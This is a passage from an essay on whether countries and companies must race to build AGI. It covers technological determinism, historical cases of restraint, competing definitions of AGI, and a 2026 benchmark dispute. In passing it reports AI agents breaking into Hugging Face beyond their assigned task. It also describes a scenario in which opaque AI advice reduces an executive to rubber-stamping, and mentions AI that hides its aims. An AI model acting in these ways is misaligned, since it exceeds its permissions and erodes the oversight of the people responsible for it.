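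This seems too optimistic given how companies now develop AI. Each commercial model is a step towards the next, so inspectors would struggle to say where ordinary AI ends and a forbidden project begins. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence on scattered computers or with much less computing power. A treaty of this kind, like sabotage, might work for some years and then fail.

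Vaynman and Volpe suggest a different arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. Such a cartel could reduce the danger that one side mistakes civilian AI for a weapon, but it would do less about an intelligence explosion inside a civilian company.

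It is also unclear how anyone would enforce a ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, and note that few concrete proposals are strong enough for the stakes. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war may be enough to enforce a ban. If so, their treaty would rely on much the same threat as MAIM and carry some of the same risk.

Countries could share safety research without first solving any of these problems. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing alignment methods in the same way, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They would also bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. However, alignment methods may be harder to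 give away than locks, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon.

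## Does the technology itself force a race?

Treaties, inspections and shared safety research would achieve little if AGI were going to arrive soon whatever anyone decided. Many supporters of racing believe something close to this. They think somebody will build AGI anyway, so a country can only choose whether to be first. Their argument depends on a theory of what drives technical change, who shapes it and how it affects society. Historians, economists and sociologists have debated such theories since the 1950s, mostly using mills, power stations and missiles as examples. The best theoretical argument for racing comes from this work. It is that societies lose out to competitors if they refuse a powerful technology. But AGI only partly meets the conditions this argument requires.

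### Two beliefs in one argument

The claim that AGI "will be built anyway" is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies must adapt to it. The claim that "it matters only who builds it" is instrumentalism, the view that a technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend on who holds it. Anyone who makes both claims assumes that people have no control over AGI's development but full control over AGI once it exists.

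This is odd but consistent, because determinists make one claim about which technologies appear and another about what those technologies do to societies, and a person can accept only the first. According to EBSCO's *Technological determinism*, some determinists think that technology is neither good nor bad in itself. Fire, for example, can warm a house or burn down a city.

If rivalry can force a country to build AGI, as people who think AGI is inevitable usually argue, it can also force the country to use AGI in ways it dislikes. Suppose a democracy wants a human to approve every decision by its military AI, while its rival lets an AI act alone and much faster. The democracy would then be under pressure to drop human approval, just as it was under pressure to build the AI. Its values would make less difference than an instrumentalist expects.

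A supporter of racing can answer that the winner escapes the competition. Nobody could put pressure on a country with a decisive strategic advantage, so its values would matter a great deal. This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's position and is internally consistent, but it requires the winner to gain that advantage and keep control of its AI. If the winner's lead is too small for dominance, the competitive pressure continues.

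### Does technology follow a single path?

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a mild determinism. He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. He then asked whether technologies have to appear in a fixed order, and whether a technology determines what kind of society uses it.

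Heilbroner thought technologies develop in a rough order. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely jumps ahead (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, for example), and that scientists can often predict in general terms what will be possible decades later. He explained the order by arguing that people can't build what they don't understand, and that they need other industries to make the parts. James Watt understood steam, but he and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to get a piston that fitted its cylinder. Heilbroner called this grounds for further research, not proof.

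Heilbroner was more cautious about society. A factory needs workers who keep to a timetable and managers who supervise them, whoever owns it. The Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries but a different political system, so Heilbroner thought Marx should have said that the steam-mill produces the industrial manager. Marx's hand-mill example is also doubtful. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites research by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords chose the water mill and tried to suppress hand-mills, because they could collect dues more easily at a central mill.

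AI does seem to follow a fixed order. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that some of the main ideas behind neural networks had little effect until computing became cheap enough to use them. After that, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was likely to find out what neural networks could do. But such an order only limits how early a technology can appear. For example, building a steam engine requires good metalworking, but a society with good metalworking might never want a steam engine.

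Heilbroner accepted this. The system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and England but flourished in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Slavery, by contrast, seems to have discouraged machinery. He concluded that determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which markets and science had sped up technical change while the means of controlling it were still "rudimentary". The problem would last until the public had far more control over technology. Heilbroner's determinism is therefore a poor reason for a government to leave AI alone, since he thought that technology seems to move by itself partly because governments do not intervene.

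### Why large systems are hard to redirect

Other writers went further than Heilbroner. In a 1954 book translated as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean the methods people adopt because they are the most efficient. He thought that people still make choices, but are under so much pressure to take the efficient option that they have little freedom. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that societies also adjust their goals to fit the tools they have, and that many of the results are unintended.

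Winner also challenged instrumentalism, arguing that some technologies suit some forms of government better than others. Nuclear power needs large plants and strict security whichever party is in office, whereas a village can own its solar panels. If AGI requires vast data centers, secrecy and guards, it will tend to concentrate power even in a democracy.

Critics complained that Ellul and Winner had treated technology, an abstraction, as something that acts. Historians who studied particular inventions closely found engineers, customers and officials with competing plans, and no single force called technology.

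Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a position between the two sides. He argued that people can steer a large technological system fairly easily while it is young, but that this gets harder as money, skilled staff and institutions gather round it. He called this technological momentum. One of his cases was the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, BASF built huge plants to make ammonia at high pressure. After the war it used its spare equipment and experts to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. By 1933 BASF was part of the combine IG Farben, which had spent heavily on synthetic petrol that could not compete with cheap imported oil. That December IG Farben agreed a price guarantee with Hitler's government.

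Each step made sense because of what the company had already built, though nobody in 1913 had planned this and chemistry did not require it. AI developers may be in a similar position. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers need uses and customers for them, and a government that promises to win the race is an attractive customer. This gives critics a reason to act early, because the momentum is growing. Dafoe agrees that, before making large investments, people should ask whether these will make it harder to change course. But he thinks many claims about lock-in are exaggerated. More money in the 1920s might have produced good electric cars some years earlier, but it could not have made up for decades of missing technology.

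### Competition as the driving force

Historians often say that a new technology opens a door but does not make anybody walk through it. In his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe agrees, but adds that it is "military–economic competition that forces us through". In his theory, many societies ignore a new technology, but one adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The others then have to copy it or lose land, trade or independence to that society. Eventually, most surviving societies use the technology, including those that would have preferred a world without it.

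The theory explains long trends without assuming that technology has a will of its own. It also explains why scholars disagree, since those who study a single invention see people making choices, while those who study centuries see recurring patterns. Dafoe compares them to scientists who study waves. Those who watch the wind or throw stones into the water would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the sea rises and falls with the Moon.

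Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, the government brought gunmakers under central control and firearms declined. He says that Japan lost the technology. Historians have since found that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops, so a safer claim is that Japan stopped improving its weapons. It could do so safely because it was at peace and the sea protected it. In 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade, and promised to come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

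Dafoe also uses Hughes's example of Britain, which long had small local power companies that suited its tradition of local government but wasted money. Dafoe says that Britain moved towards a national grid in the Second World War, but Parliament had ordered one in 1926, after the First World War showed how weak local supply was. Either way, Britain kept a system it liked until competition made it too expensive.

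There is statistical support for the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt foreign technology to avoid being open to attack or coercion. Over about 200 years, they found, countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram proposed a similar theory, that better technology makes a society more likely to survive, as a way to repair Marx's account of history.

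The theory gives only probabilities, so it can't predict which technology will win. The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks some version of Darwin's principles probably applies to societies, but he denies that social scientists must therefore change how they work. They would still have to find out, case by case, who was competing, for what, and how much the losers lost.

### Would competition force countries to build AGI?

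Dafoe's mechanism supports a race to AGI only if the competition is severe and acts quickly, and the technology helps whoever adopts it.

Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined greatly. Britain, for example, has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it does not risk invasion if it adopts a technology late. He adds that warnings about falling behind an adversary still move politicians. Economic competition remains strong and will almost certainly push companies and countries to use AI that works, but the case for racing needs a reason to build a system that doesn't exist yet. Japan could see Perry's steamships, and the countries that Milner and Solstad studied were mostly copying machines that already worked somewhere else.

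With AGI, governments have to act on a forecast. Dafoe accounts for this with the idea of vicarious selection, which comes from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test models in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes to learn which wings work. Governments likewise try to predict who would lose a contest and adapt beforehand. Wind tunnel tests are reliable because the air in the tunnel behaves like the air outside, but governments' forecasts can be unreliable. Washington's forecasts of Soviet missiles around 1960 were wrong, and forecasts of what AGI would do in a war are harder to check.

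The severity also depends on whether the rival would continue by itself. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, by the writer Nate Sharpe (2025), argued for restraint. In the forum discussion of it, the researcher Carl Shulman raised the familiar objection that a country which pauses alone gives up some of its lead. Another reader pointed out that Chinese developers copy American models, so an American pause would slow them down too. Shulman accepted that there was some truth in this but still expected the gap to shrink. He thought the slowing would mostly come early, when it matters less.

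The pressure to adopt a new technology can build slowly. Japan fell behind for about two centuries before anybody forced it to change. If two economies started at the same size and a new technology raised growth in one of them from 3 to 5 per cent a year, that economy would take about 36 years to become twice as large as the other. A country that adopted the technology six months late would fall about 1 per cent behind. If AGI raised growth to 30 per cent, a six-month lead would make the early adopter about 12 per cent larger, and a lead of about three years would make it twice as large.

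These growth rates are invented, but they show how much the argument for haste depends on an intelligence explosion. With ordinary growth, competition might still eventually bring AGI to every country, but each would have years to be careful. Competition rules out a delay of a few months only if growth is explosive. A determinist who expects AGI to spread like electricity therefore has no argument for haste.

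AGI could harm those who adopt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that competition may push people to hand over decisions even to an obedient AI. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against AGI, describes a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions, so she has to rely on one too. Its advice is nearly always good and she can't follow its reasoning, so she ends up only clicking to approve. Aguirre concludes that no human party would win the race. That goes too far, because it depends on nobody learning to control AGI in time.

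Dafoe's theory allows for this outcome. He places environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a society can defeat its neighbours and still ruin the land it lives on. A country that beat its rivals to AGI and then lost control of it would fail in the same way. Natural selection also weeds out bad designs only because others survive, so it could not correct the mistake if one country's misaligned AGI destroyed every country.

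The theory predicts that countries may race, but it does not show that a race would be good for them. It describes the same trap as the models of rivals who neglect safety, over a longer period and with more countries. Anyone who fully accepts the theory has a strong reason to want an agreement, since only a change in the competition itself would remove the pressure.

Dafoe thinks people should keep trying, but on problems where competition won't cancel out their effort. Researchers worried about safety developed human feedback, a method of training AI to follow instructions, but he suspects that companies would have developed it a couple of years later anyway, because customers want chatbots that do as they are told. He thinks it is more useful to work on dangers that customers won't pay to prevent, such as an AI that hides its aims. He compares this with inventing the seat belt before the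 car.

### Who made nuclear missiles accurate?

If competition selects technologies, the effect should be easiest to see in weapons. Early American nuclear missiles could miss their targets by a mile or more, while the MX missile of the 1980s missed by about 100 metres. In his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie showed how much work this improvement took, though many engineers and officials regarded it as the ordinary progress of a maturing technology.

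The improvement came from inertial guidance, in which instruments inside a missile measure its own movements, so it needs no outside signal. In the 1940s some physicists doubted that this could work over long distances. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built up a laboratory to prove that it could, found military sponsors, and taught many of the officers who later bought such systems. The sponsors needed different levels of accuracy. Air Force planners wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos, while the Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, to threaten cities, where a miss of a mile made little difference.

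How much accuracy is worth depends on the target. Against a hardened silo, the effect of a warhead varies roughly with

(explosive power)^(2/3) / (miss distance)².

Halving the miss distance is therefore as good as making the bomb eight times as powerful. That greatly helps a country that plans to attack silos, but it is nearly useless to one that only wants to deter an attack by threatening to destroy cities. Whether the United States needed accurate missiles was a question of strategy, and the armed services disagreed about it.

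Airlines also bought inertial navigation. Once the instruments were accurate enough to get an airliner across an ocean, manufacturers competed mainly on reliability and cost, and the push for greater accuracy faded. The technology took a different path because these buyers wanted something else. MacKenzie concluded that a technical trend can last partly because people expect it to last and invest accordingly.

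Dafoe could fairly reply that both superpowers ended up with highly accurate missiles, and that the US Navy's later Trident could threaten silos. This suggests that rivalry limited what the institutions could choose in the long run. But no war ever tested these missiles against silos. Officials chose them based on judgments about what a nuclear war would require, and laboratories with contracts at stake helped form those judgments.

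AI has trends that look just as natural. Dafoe mentions Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of components on a chip, and the scaling laws that let developers predict how much a model will improve when trained with more computing power. A scaling law describes something real about the models and predicts what a developer will get for its money, but it doesn't show whether anybody should spend that money or explain how AGI became the goal.

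### Is AGI inevitable?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is a bold recent statement of determinism. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there, so the founders have something to gain if readers agree.

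Like Heilbroner, Barnett and his co-founders rely on simultaneous discovery. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his co-founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only in about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. They also point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, street grids, taxes and professional armies after developing separately for more than 10,000 years.

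The simultaneous discoveries show that an invention is likely to come soon once its ingredients exist and people want it, but they are weaker evidence that it would come without that demand. Bell and Gray had both been looking for ways to send several telegraph messages along one wire, because telegraph companies would pay for that. OpenAI likewise trained GPT-4 soon after doing so became possible because investors had already provided the money.

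Comparisons between civilisations are less tidy than the essay suggests. The Inca ruled millions of people with neither writing nor wheeled vehicles. *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological history, adds the example of Cahokia, a large and hierarchical society in North America that also had no writing. It warns that people often define a civilisation by its technologies, which makes it trivially true that all civilisations developed them. But modern cases matter more for AI, and *No True Scotland* also quotes a later chapter in which Heilbroner argued that technical change followed a clearer path under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome.

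Some of the usual counterexamples to technological determinism are weak too. *Technological inevitability* (2008) rejects determinism by naming two technologies that were never fully developed, the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. But archaeologists now think the Romans used water mills widely, and Betamax lost to a rival format, VHS, so home video arrived anyway. It is much easier to show that people could have chosen another version of a technology than that they could have done without it.

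In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Pi (2025) raises a different objection, that the inevitability of AGI is a story people have constructed, and points out that experts disagree widely about whether and when AGI will arrive. That disagreement is a good reason to doubt any confident date, but it does not show that AGI depends on human choice, because a technology could be both inevitable and hard to predict. Pi's stronger point is that people who regard AGI as inevitable stop asking whether they want it. Dotson (2015) makes a related point about democracy, that determinism discourages citizens from thinking they have a say.

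Barnett and his co-founders admit that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology with large advantages, and deny only that anyone can give it up for good. But many critics of the race are asking for a delay, to give safety research more time. *The inevitability fetish* separates three claims that people often run together: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everybody should speed it up. Something can be inevitable without being worth speeding up, as death is. The founders of Mechanize also argue for speed on the grounds that automation would bring medical cures and great wealth, but those benefits would have to outweigh the dangers whether or not automation is inevitable. A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute accuses them of using inevitability to excuse people who choose to speed up harmful technologies.

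Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, has also made an argument that is hard to reconcile with the essay. In a reply to Sharpe a few months earlier, he denied that AI companies are caught in a race they would all prefer to avoid. He argued that each company already takes much of the danger into account, because its founders and staff would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and that companies choose different speeds because they disagree about how large the danger is. Gan's model suggests that a company may still give the danger too little weight, and Barnett's reply leaves out what a company gains by being first. But if he is right, companies would slow down if they saw evidence that AI was more dangerous than they thought. The future of AI would then depend on what people believe and would not already be settled.

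### Technologies that countries gave up

Sharpe's examples of restraint are biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning. Barnett and his co-founders reply that restraint is easy when a technology has good substitutes or pays off slowly. Nuclear power had coal and gas as substitutes, and cloning people would take decades to give anybody an advantage. They think the proper test is a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. The table adds some cases to theirs and shows the strength of the military incentive in each.

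| Technology | What countries did | Military incentive |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cloning** | Many countries banned it | Almost none |
| **Nuclear-powered bombers** | The United States cancelled its programme in 1961, after about 15 years | Strong, until long-range missiles could do the job |
| **Biological weapons** | The United States gave them up in 1969 and a 1972 treaty banned them, but the Soviet Union secretly continued | Moderate, since they are slow and can infect the attacker's own side |
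| **Missile defences** | The superpowers limited them by treaty from 1972 to 2002 | Strong |
| **Nuclear test explosions** | The five oldest nuclear powers had stopped by the end of 1996 | Strong, though all five already had tested arsenals |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Nine countries have them; many others could have built them and did not | Very strong |

Civilian cases such as cloning, or the supersonic airliner that the United States abandoned in 1971, are weak evidence about AGI because no government feared that a rival would use them to dominate it. The bomber shows only that armies drop a weapon when they find a better one. Germany decided not to build an atomic bomb during the war because its army thought the work would take too long, rather than out of restraint.

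Nuclear weapons are a more mixed case than the founders of Mechanize suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Far fewer did, partly because American allies relied on American protection and partly because of a treaty with inspections. South Africa built six and dismantled them. So countries can give up even a very powerful weapon if they feel safe without it. But the United States and the Soviet Union never gave theirs up. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

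The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best precedent for two rivals limiting something that both want. Each could see that if it built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and satellites let each check what the other was doing. The limits were also easier to accept because the defences of the time did not work very well. Biological weapons resemble AGI in that they endanger whoever uses them. That danger helped persuade the United States to give them up, but not the Soviet Union, and the treaty banning them did not provide for inspections.

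None of these cases involved two rivals who both expected a technology to be decisive and gave it up before either had it. Sharpe concedes that his precedents are imperfect, and that AGI would be harder to verify and more tempting to build. The record therefore suggests that restraint over AGI would be difficult, though a handful of cases cannot show that it is impossible. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that determinists overlook the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. In 1950, for example, neither side could have checked compliance with the missile treaty, because there were no satellites to count launchers. For AGI, the equivalent would be a reliable way to see what a data center is being used for.

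## Who made AGI the finish line?

The Cold War superpowers could limit their missile defences because both knew what a missile defence was. A race also needs a goal that the competitors recognise, or nobody can tell who is ahead or when it is over. Companies and governments use the term AGI to mean different things, and it already exists under some definitions but may never be built under others. Sociologists have studied how people who want different things from an invention come to agree on what it is, and their work helps to explain how AGI became a goal and who could still change that goal.

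### How the bicycle got its shape

The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, rejected the idea that a design wins simply because it works best. Their approach, the social construction of technology, holds that social groups settle what a technology is for and which version of it wins. It has three main ideas:

- **Relevant social groups** are sets of people who see a technology in the same way. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* recommends finding them by looking for people who talk about it in the same terms. They need not be users. In the history of the bicycle, one group consisted of people who disliked cyclists.
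- **Interpretive flexibility** means that the same object is a different thing to each group. In the words of *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, there are "as many artifacts as there are interpretations".
- **Closure** comes when the groups stop arguing about what the thing is, and its design settles.

Pinch and Bijker's main example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, often called the penny-farthing. Its riders, described in a passage they quote as "young men of means and nerve", used it for sport. Convention kept most women on tricycles, and other people thought the machine was a menace. Some groups therefore wanted more speed and others fewer falls. In 1879 Harry Lawson designed a lower machine with a chain to the back wheel. Many rival designs followed, and it was 1898 before everybody took "safety bicycle" to mean a machine with low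 wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

According to a later review, *The Social Construction of Technology*, design stops when the groups that count accept that the thing works for them, even if the original problem remains unsolved. Someone can declare the problem solved, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. One manufacturer, for example, advertised a modified high-wheeled bicycle as giving "almost absolute safety". People can also redefine the problem. John Dunlop developed the air tyre to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not much mind, but they adopted it as a way to go faster after they saw it win races.

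### Six ways to tell that AGI has arrived

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) collects 19 accounts of AGI and related ideas. The earliest to use the phrase came from Mark Gubrud in 1997, in a warning that new technologies could start an arms race. He meant AI that could replace human brains in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", from running a mine to planning a battle. Today's definitions come mostly from people who want to build AGI, measure it or study its dangers.

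| Who defines it | What counts as AGI | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Charter, 2018** | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | The Charter names no test |
| **Microsoft and OpenAI, in a reported 2023 agreement** | Systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits | Accounts and forecasts |
| **François Chollet, who designs AI benchmarks** | A system that learns new skills efficiently and solves problems it was not built or trained for | Nobody can make a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI |
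| **Google DeepMind researchers, 2023** | A series of levels, based on how well and how widely a system performs | Separate tests for each level |
| **Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, 2022** | Flexible intelligence, as resourceful and reliable as a human's | Success in three of five tasks, one of which is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| **Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025** | A system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and pursues complex goals alone | Comparison with the best people in each field |

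The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not another. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. An AI company could make as much from many modest products and would then have AGI under the reported agreement, but a company that gave away a system better than any human scientist would not.

The agreement mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, the companies were arranging closure between themselves, and nobody else had to accept the result.

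Governments use still other definitions of AGI. An American official who reads China's plans with the U.S.-China commission's demanding definition in mind will conclude that China is racing to build AGI of that kind, though the plans' drafters may not have had that goal.

### A score of 99.9 per cent

The disagreement over definitions became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, publishes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say the puzzles measure how well a system learns an unfamiliar task from a few examples, which they call "a core aspect of intelligence". In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams competed on the second version of the test, and the best scored 24 per cent. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that AGI still needed new ideas.

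The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize tested Astra twice, with different software connecting the model to the games:

- With the standard software, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000.
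- With an adapter for OpenAI's models, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long sessions. It scored 99.9 per cent, at a cost of $19,000.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the higher score and revised five of its published figures after the launch. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

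ARC Prize still gave the model considerable credit. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported that on 96 per cent of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person it had tested. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement, said that Astra had in effect reached human performance on this benchmark. The dispute was over whether that amounts to AGI.

The lower score is better for judging who is ahead, because the standard software treats all companies alike. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, because a person playing the games remembers their own reasoning. ARC Prize and OpenAI had argued about this before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said companies could use general settings that are available to all their customers, but not software made for the benchmark.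 The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI's earlier model at a disadvantage.

By Chollet's definition, AGI arrives when nobody can devise another test that people find easy but the best models fail. One solved test can't settle the matter, so the question after Astra is whether a fourth version can still be such a test. OpenAI could fairly complain that this lets the testers move the finish line each time somebody reaches it, but a company also chooses the finish line when it picks a test on which it has just done well. OpenAI's announcement resembles rhetorical closure, and it failed at least partly because the test's makers did not accept it.

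If OpenAI was right, someone won the race to AGI in September 2026, and little changed. OpenAI did not come to dominate its rivals, and within weeks it paused the training of its most capable models. Supporters of racing would have to say that the real finish line is further on, and officials have begun to talk as if it is. The White House Accord and the American name for the talks with China both refer to "super intelligence", a term that Beijing leaves out of its name for the talks.

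### Should anyone aim at AGI?

Some critics would abandon the goal altogether. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 16 researchers from universities, non-profit groups and companies that include Google, argue that AGI makes six existing problems in AI research worse:

- People use the same word and assume that they agree.
- Vague goals encourage bad science, since nobody can say which result would prove a claim wrong.
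- Researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it contains political and ethical choices.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goal wins. In the past, for instance, industry bet heavily on "expert systems" and neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI.
- Developers promise a tool that does everything and put off deciding what it should do.
- Researchers leave out other disciplines and the people whom the technology will affect.

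They recommend many specific goals instead of one general one, with computing power spread more evenly among those goals and more people involved in choosing them. They also consider defining AGI better as an alternative, and credit the Google DeepMind researchers for trying. They reply that people like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for any definition to overcome.

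Their account of the word is persuasive, and the six scores of AGI's arrival above support it. They offer less evidence that AGI causes the other problems, most of which they also find in AI research unrelated to AGI. The strongest reason to aim for generality is that it has worked. A single general model now does well at mathematics, programming and hacking, and specialised systems have lost ground in fields such as translation. But specialised systems can also be extremely valuable. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, is a good example of what critics mean when they say that narrower AI could deliver much of the benefit.

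In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that AGI became a goal because wealthy followers of seven overlapping movements wanted a technological utopia. The movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL, include transhumanism, which seeks to overcome the limits of human biology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace them back to twentieth-century eugenics. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* tells a related history, from Cold War strategists to Bostrom's book and the donors who paid for research on AI risk.

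This explains why particular people found AGI attractive, but an idea with bad origins can still be right. People in these movements also disagree sharply about racing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to spread the idea of superintelligence, wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. And companies that want revenue would have good reasons to build general systems even if none of these movements had existed.

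Gebru and Torres's second argument, which is harder to answer, is about engineering. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. They can test a car's brakes on wet roads and at high speeds because they know what brakes are for. A company that advertises a system for learning and acting in any environment can't list those conditions, so it can't show that the system is safe in all of them. Developers do test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but these tests cover only the dangers they thought of. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they went well outside the task the company had set them. Gebru and Torres prefer systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test against that purpose.

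### What the goal crowds out

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies how algorithms affect people's rights, is more concerned that AGI draws attention away from other problems. Writing for the group in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who treat AGI as certain ask only how to align it, and so see data centers' use of energy and water, discrimination by algorithms and the power of large companies as minor matters.

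Müller and Spielkamp also object to arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction, and 10 trillion people might otherwise live in the future. By this reasoning, the project saves 100 billion lives on average, far more than any hospital could. The result looks like a measurement, but the 1 per cent is a personal judgment. They add that such calculations leave out rights and slower dangers that are hard to model, such as an erosion of democracy that leaves a country unable to respond to a crisis.

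The objection to that argument is a good one, but the case against racing does not depend on the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangers that could kill 100 million people, most of whom are alive now. Someone who gives no weight to the far future can still think such a risk deserves a lot of attention. AlgorithmWatch itself says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to AGI as the sole focus.

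Recent laws partly fit the complaint. California and New York acted on catastrophic risks, while Colorado weakened its rules on everyday uses of AI and the European Union postponed some of its own. But the lawsuit over Colorado's law and the delays in Europe's technical standards had little to do with people who fear superintelligence. Laws about everyday uses also apply to many more companies, so they attract more opponents.

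Money may be a clearer case. O'Sullivan writes that as resources go to AGI, other approaches are neglected because researchers go where the salaries and computers are. The prediction that AI will develop this way then comes true partly because people paid for it. He also notes that for decades, forecasts have put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, soon enough to justify investment but too far off for anyone to be held to account. This pattern is real, but it is less reassuring now that models have reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult.

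In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, says definitions of AGI are "all over the map" and that defence contractors and military offices profit from warning that China may win. He worries more about ordinary failures, such as commanders who trust AI too much, long wars that AI fails to win, or a financial crisis when investors lose faith. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero because he thinks computers don't care about anything and so can't exercise judgment. That estimate is far too confident. Even if he is right about judgment, a system that doesn't care about anything can still find security flaws, and a rival can use it to harm an army.

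### First, or most widely used?

Other scholars accept that AI is important but doubt that being first matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power by spreading through the whole economy. This spread takes decades and favours countries that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. His argument challenges the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

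In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American factories used for everything from sewing machines to bicycles. In the 1980s many Americans feared Japan, which was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips. But the United States put computers to use in more industries, partly because its universities trained more people in software.

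Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects over a long time. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work to use them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

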